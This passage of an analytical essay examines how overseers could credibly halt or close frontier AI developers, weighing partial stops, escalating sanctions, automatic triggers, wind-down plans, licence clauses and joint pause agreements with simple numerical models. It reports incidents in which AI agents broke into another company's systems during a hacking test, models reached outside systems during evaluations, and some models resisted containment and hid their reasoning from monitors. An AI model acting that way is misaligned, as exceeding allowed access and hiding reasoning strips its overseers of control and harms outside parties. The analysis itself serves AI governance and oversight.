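Both companies have been more willing to stop part of their work than all of it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, then restarted smaller runs under stricter controls. It held back one large run until August 28. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

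Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had no part in the incident but was better at hacking. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, but that new safeguards made it safe enough to release. Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

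Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after its models had reached real outside systems during tests. It also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

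Amodei called the six weeks lost to these stops "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if each extra month gives researchers a 2 percent chance of learning how to make AI safe, as assumed earlier, a six-week delay prevents only about 3 percent of the expected harm, and less if a rival takes the lead. The delay may help more by making Anthropic's own model safer. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's record as mixed, with some choices that gave up near-term profit for safety and others that did not.

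As far as the companies have disclosed, their own managers ordered all of these stops. The stops show that managers will accept a modest loss when they see a danger themselves, but this is only weak evidence that the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust would stop a company whose managers disagreed.

Some employees think such measures are no longer enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at both companies doubt their strongest models can ever be released safely. The sources said these models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could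 slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was expensive.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't tell us how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree. If many do, fewer would rebuild the work elsewhere after a closure, and q is higher than in 2023.

The report also shows a gap in overseers' current powers. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but a model can do harm without being released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

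### Stops that escalate

An overseer could instead have a series of steps, such as blocking a release, restricting internal use, halting training, and finally closing the company. The early steps have a low c, so the overseer can threaten them sincerely. This is the pyramid of sanctions again, and it works only if each step follows from the one below.

A bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require something similar. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, says companies would have to maintain the technical means to suspend risky accounts, cut off users, stop a model's operations and shut it down fully. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ordinary violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, and ignoring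 an emergency shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it could defy an order and pay the maximum fine with 11 percent of its revenue. (A court might then step in, but that would take time.)

Partial stops may also make a full closure look less likely. Suppose a company's expected harm is 100, and halting its training would prevent 70 of that at a cost of 10. With q at 0.3, closing the company as well would prevent only 9 of the remaining 30, at a cost of 40. An overseer who can halt training would therefore not want to close the company, and the company's leaders would know this.

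That is no great loss if the halt works. But the leaders might secretly resume training, which would return the expected harm to 100 and leave the overseer with the same empty threat as before. One remedy is for the overseer to announce that it will close the company if the leaders disobey a partial stop. The leaders could not claim to have misjudged what was allowed. Even an overseer with a single company would have a reason to follow through, because letting the leaders off would also take away its power to order partial stops.

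### Triggers that act without a fresh decision

An automatic trigger raises π by taking the decision away from an overseer who would find it too painful. AI companies have begun to use small triggers of this kind. OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. Anthropic plans an experimental 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier, before using it in research to make later models more capable. Because the wait doesn't require evidence of danger, nobody can argue against it by saying the evidence is too weak.

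Automatic triggers sometimes fire by mistake, and the damage depends on what they set off. In the earlier example of ten closures, the nine mistaken ones did 360 units of damage. Nine mistaken two-week halts in training, at 1 unit each, would do 9. Automatic triggers are therefore much better suited to short halts than to closures.

A short stop can still turn into a long one if work resumes only when the overseer approves. An overseer who can't decide normally lets the company carry on, but under this rule the work stays stopped until they approve it. Anthropic's ban on live internet access works this way, since it lasts until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches the behavior that worried it. But Anthropic both imposed the ban and decides when to lift it. For the design to make much difference, an outside overseer would have to decide when the ban ends.

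People can also rewrite a trigger, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, or avoid the event that sets it off, as prosecutors did when they chose which charge to bring against TD Bank. A company could make rewriting harder by putting the trigger in an agreement with a state, as OpenAI did with some of its safety commitments, or by having changes take effect only after a year. But a badly chosen threshold would then also last a year, and the technology might change completely in that time.

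Banking gives a reason for caution about relying on automatic rules. After the 2008 crisis, regulators had large international banks issue "CoCos," bonds that absorb losses once a bank's capital falls below a set level. Regulators intended CoCos to keep banks running through turbulent periods, but *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and Albert Choi arguing that they do not.

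### Planning the closure in advance

A wind-down plan lowers c by deciding beforehand what happens to the people and property that a closure would affect. Large banks already write such plans, but regulators have been reluctant to rely on them. Silicon Valley Bank filed one with the FDIC in 2022, but Zhang recounts that officials set it aside the following March and used emergency guarantees instead. Switzerland also did not use its plan for Credit Suisse.

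Zhang argues that the shutdown plans for the largest banks deal with one bank at a time and can't calm a panic about all of them. Zhang also thinks officials are very unlikely to try an untested tool during a panic, when a mistake could put millions of people out of work. Zhang proposes extending the system to banks just below the largest, so that officials can practice on failures where mistakes would do less harm and show that they are willing to use the system.

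For AI developers, the closest published work is about withdrawing a single model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommends that a developer offer customers a substitute such as an earlier model, explain why it has withdrawn the current one, and write contracts that allow it to restrict access in an emergency. A plan for shutting down a whole company would need substitutes from other companies, because the closed company's earlier models would be unavailable too. The customers who most need uninterrupted service, such as hospitals, could arrange these substitutes in advance and test them once a year.

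Overseers could rehearse a shutdown by ordering short, planned interruptions. Anthropic had an unplanned rehearsal in June 2026, when it disabled Fable and Mythos for 18 days and customers fell back on its older models. Planned interruptions would annoy customers, but they would show which customers could cope and improve the overseer's estimate of c.

The model weights are harder to plan for. They may be the company's most valuable property, so creditors will want them sold, but if the weights are dangerous, a sale would defeat the purpose of the closure. The law is also unsettled. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, explains that an AI system may combine a company's own code and data with licensed parts and other firms' infrastructure, which makes it hard to say what creditors can claim. Baker Donelson, another firm, points out that weights are commonly protected only as trade secrets, and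 that this protection requires the owner to have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Companies in trouble have often cut their security staff, so they may struggle to meet that requirement.

Theft during a closure could therefore push q close to zero. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns that a developer can't decommission systems that others build from leaked weights. A wind-down plan would have to keep paying the security staff after everyone else had left, and name who may authorize destroying the weights. The profile also suggests that developers set up a direct line to their cloud operators, who could physically shut down the hardware immediately on request. This would help an overseer only if the operators had also agreed to take the overseer's orders.

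Compensating outsiders would lower c further. ITT's letter of credit came too late, so a developer should pay for the compensation while it is prosperous. A levy of 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would raise about $680 million a year, which could pay for a lot of help for customers who have to switch. But Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $276 billion, so no plausible levy would cover those suppliers' losses.

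### Keeping people and technology from moving

Closing a company achieves more if its work can't restart at a partner. Forbidding staff from joining one would be hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because the state doesn't enforce most agreements not to compete. An overseer could instead pay employees to stay for a year and help with the wind-down. That might work for people who already have doubts about the technology, but it would be very expensive for the rest, since Microsoft was prepared to spend about $32 million per employee to take over OpenAI's staff in 2023.

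Licences are easier to control than people. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032. A new agreement could suspend that licence whenever the Foundation closes the company for safety reasons. This would raise q, and it would also raise L because leaders would gain less by moving to a partner that could not use the old technology. Microsoft would presumably want something in return, such as a lower price. The clause could still fail, because a partner that holds the weights can keep a copy, and it could go to court over whether the closure was really about safety.

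Executives might also lose part of their pay if the company closes. In the earlier example, leaders lost only 10 because they could keep 80 percent of what they had by moving to a partner. Holding back another 30 of their pay for several years, and cancelling it if the company closes, would raise their loss to 40. Any chance of closure above 25 percent would then deter them, whereas previously even certain closure did not.

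Leaders who would lose a fortune in any closure have a strong reason to hide evidence of danger and organize an override. It would be safer to cancel pay only for those who broke a rule, and to protect the pay of anyone who reported the problem. Money also matters less to some leaders than to others. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their equity to charity, so losing it would hurt the charities more than the founders.

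### A second key

Giving a second body a say weakens the threat of closure if both bodies must agree, and strengthens it if either can act alone. Suppose each would order a closure 30 percent of the time, independently of the other. If both must agree, the chance of closure is 9 percent, well below the 20 percent that deterred leaders in the original example. If either can act alone, it is 51 percent. Letting either act alone also produces more mistakes. If each body would wrongly close a careful company 5 percent of the time, the company would be wrongly closed almost 10 percent of the time.

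The bodies also need to be independent in practice. If both get their information from the company, or both fear the same stock market crash, they will tend to hesitate at the same time. The FDIC has its own reason to act, because its insurance fund pays for the losses that delay causes.

Most current proposals for AI would let outsiders inspect a company but not stop it. Under Amodei's first step, evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. They could raise π indirectly by giving the Trust evidence that doesn't come from management.

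OpenAI's proposed federal framework would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to evaluate each major release beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Forbidding release until the evaluation is finished would prevent the latter, but an understaffed agency would then delay every company's releases and might start approving models without looking closely.

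In June 2026 the government influenced releases without such a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the administration asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily in the same month that it restricted Anthropic's models, and calls the result a "de facto" licensing scheme. A request depends on the company's goodwill, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if OpenAI refused.

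### Agreements that bind rivals

Every design so far applies to one company, and competitors can undo much of its effect on q. An agreement to stop together would deal with this directly. Each company could promise to stop if the others did, so none would have to go first.

The details of a pause are difficult to work out. In June, Anthropic proposed rules on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it. It loosely modeled the proposal on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Companies would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Amodei adds that some agreements between companies face legal obstacles and would need the government's support.

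A conditional promise can also serve as an excuse, because a company that offers to stop when everyone else does may never have to. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's call was not genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." The six-week delay in November is some evidence against this, but a real pause would be a much larger sacrifice.

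In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should set its own pace and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei lends this objection some support when he writes in his essay that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." An agreement that freezes every company's position benefits the leader. It might still be worth having if it prevented a disaster, but rivals would have reason to bargain over the terms, and a government would be better suited to oversee it than the leading company.

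### Two designs combined

A funded wind-down plan and a clause suspending the partner's licence address different parts of the problem, so a company could adopt both. In the first example, the expected harm is 100, q is 0.3 and c is 40. The leaders gain 10 from the risk and lose only 10 in a closure, because they can move to a partner. They know only that c is between 20 and 60, with every value equally likely.

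Suppose the plan lowers c by 8, whatever it was before. The licence clause raises q to 0.38. It also makes the partner's offer less attractive, which raises the leaders' loss to 20.

| Design | Harm prevented by closing | Overseer's real cost | Chance of closure, as leaders see it | Leaders' expected loss | Leaders' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 40 | 25% | 2.5 | Take the risk |
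| Wind-down plan | 30 | 32 | 45% | 4.5 | Take the risk |
| Licence clause | 38 | 40 | 45% | 9 | Take the risk |
| Both | 38 | 32 | 65% | 13 | Comply |

When the two designs are used together, the overseer would actually close the company, and the leaders comply because they have enough to lose. Either design alone fails to make the threat credible or deter the leaders, so someone who tried them one at a time might wrongly conclude that both were useless.

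The result is fragile, though. If growth raises c by another 6, closing the company is no longer worthwhile, so the overseer would have to keep updating the plan and increasing the fund as the company grew. The leaders also have to know about both designs, which means publishing them. If the leaders think an override has more than about a 23 percent chance of undoing the closure, their expected loss falls below 10 and they take the risk again. At Anthropic, where the founders and employees together can apparently overrule the Trust, that chance could easily be higher.
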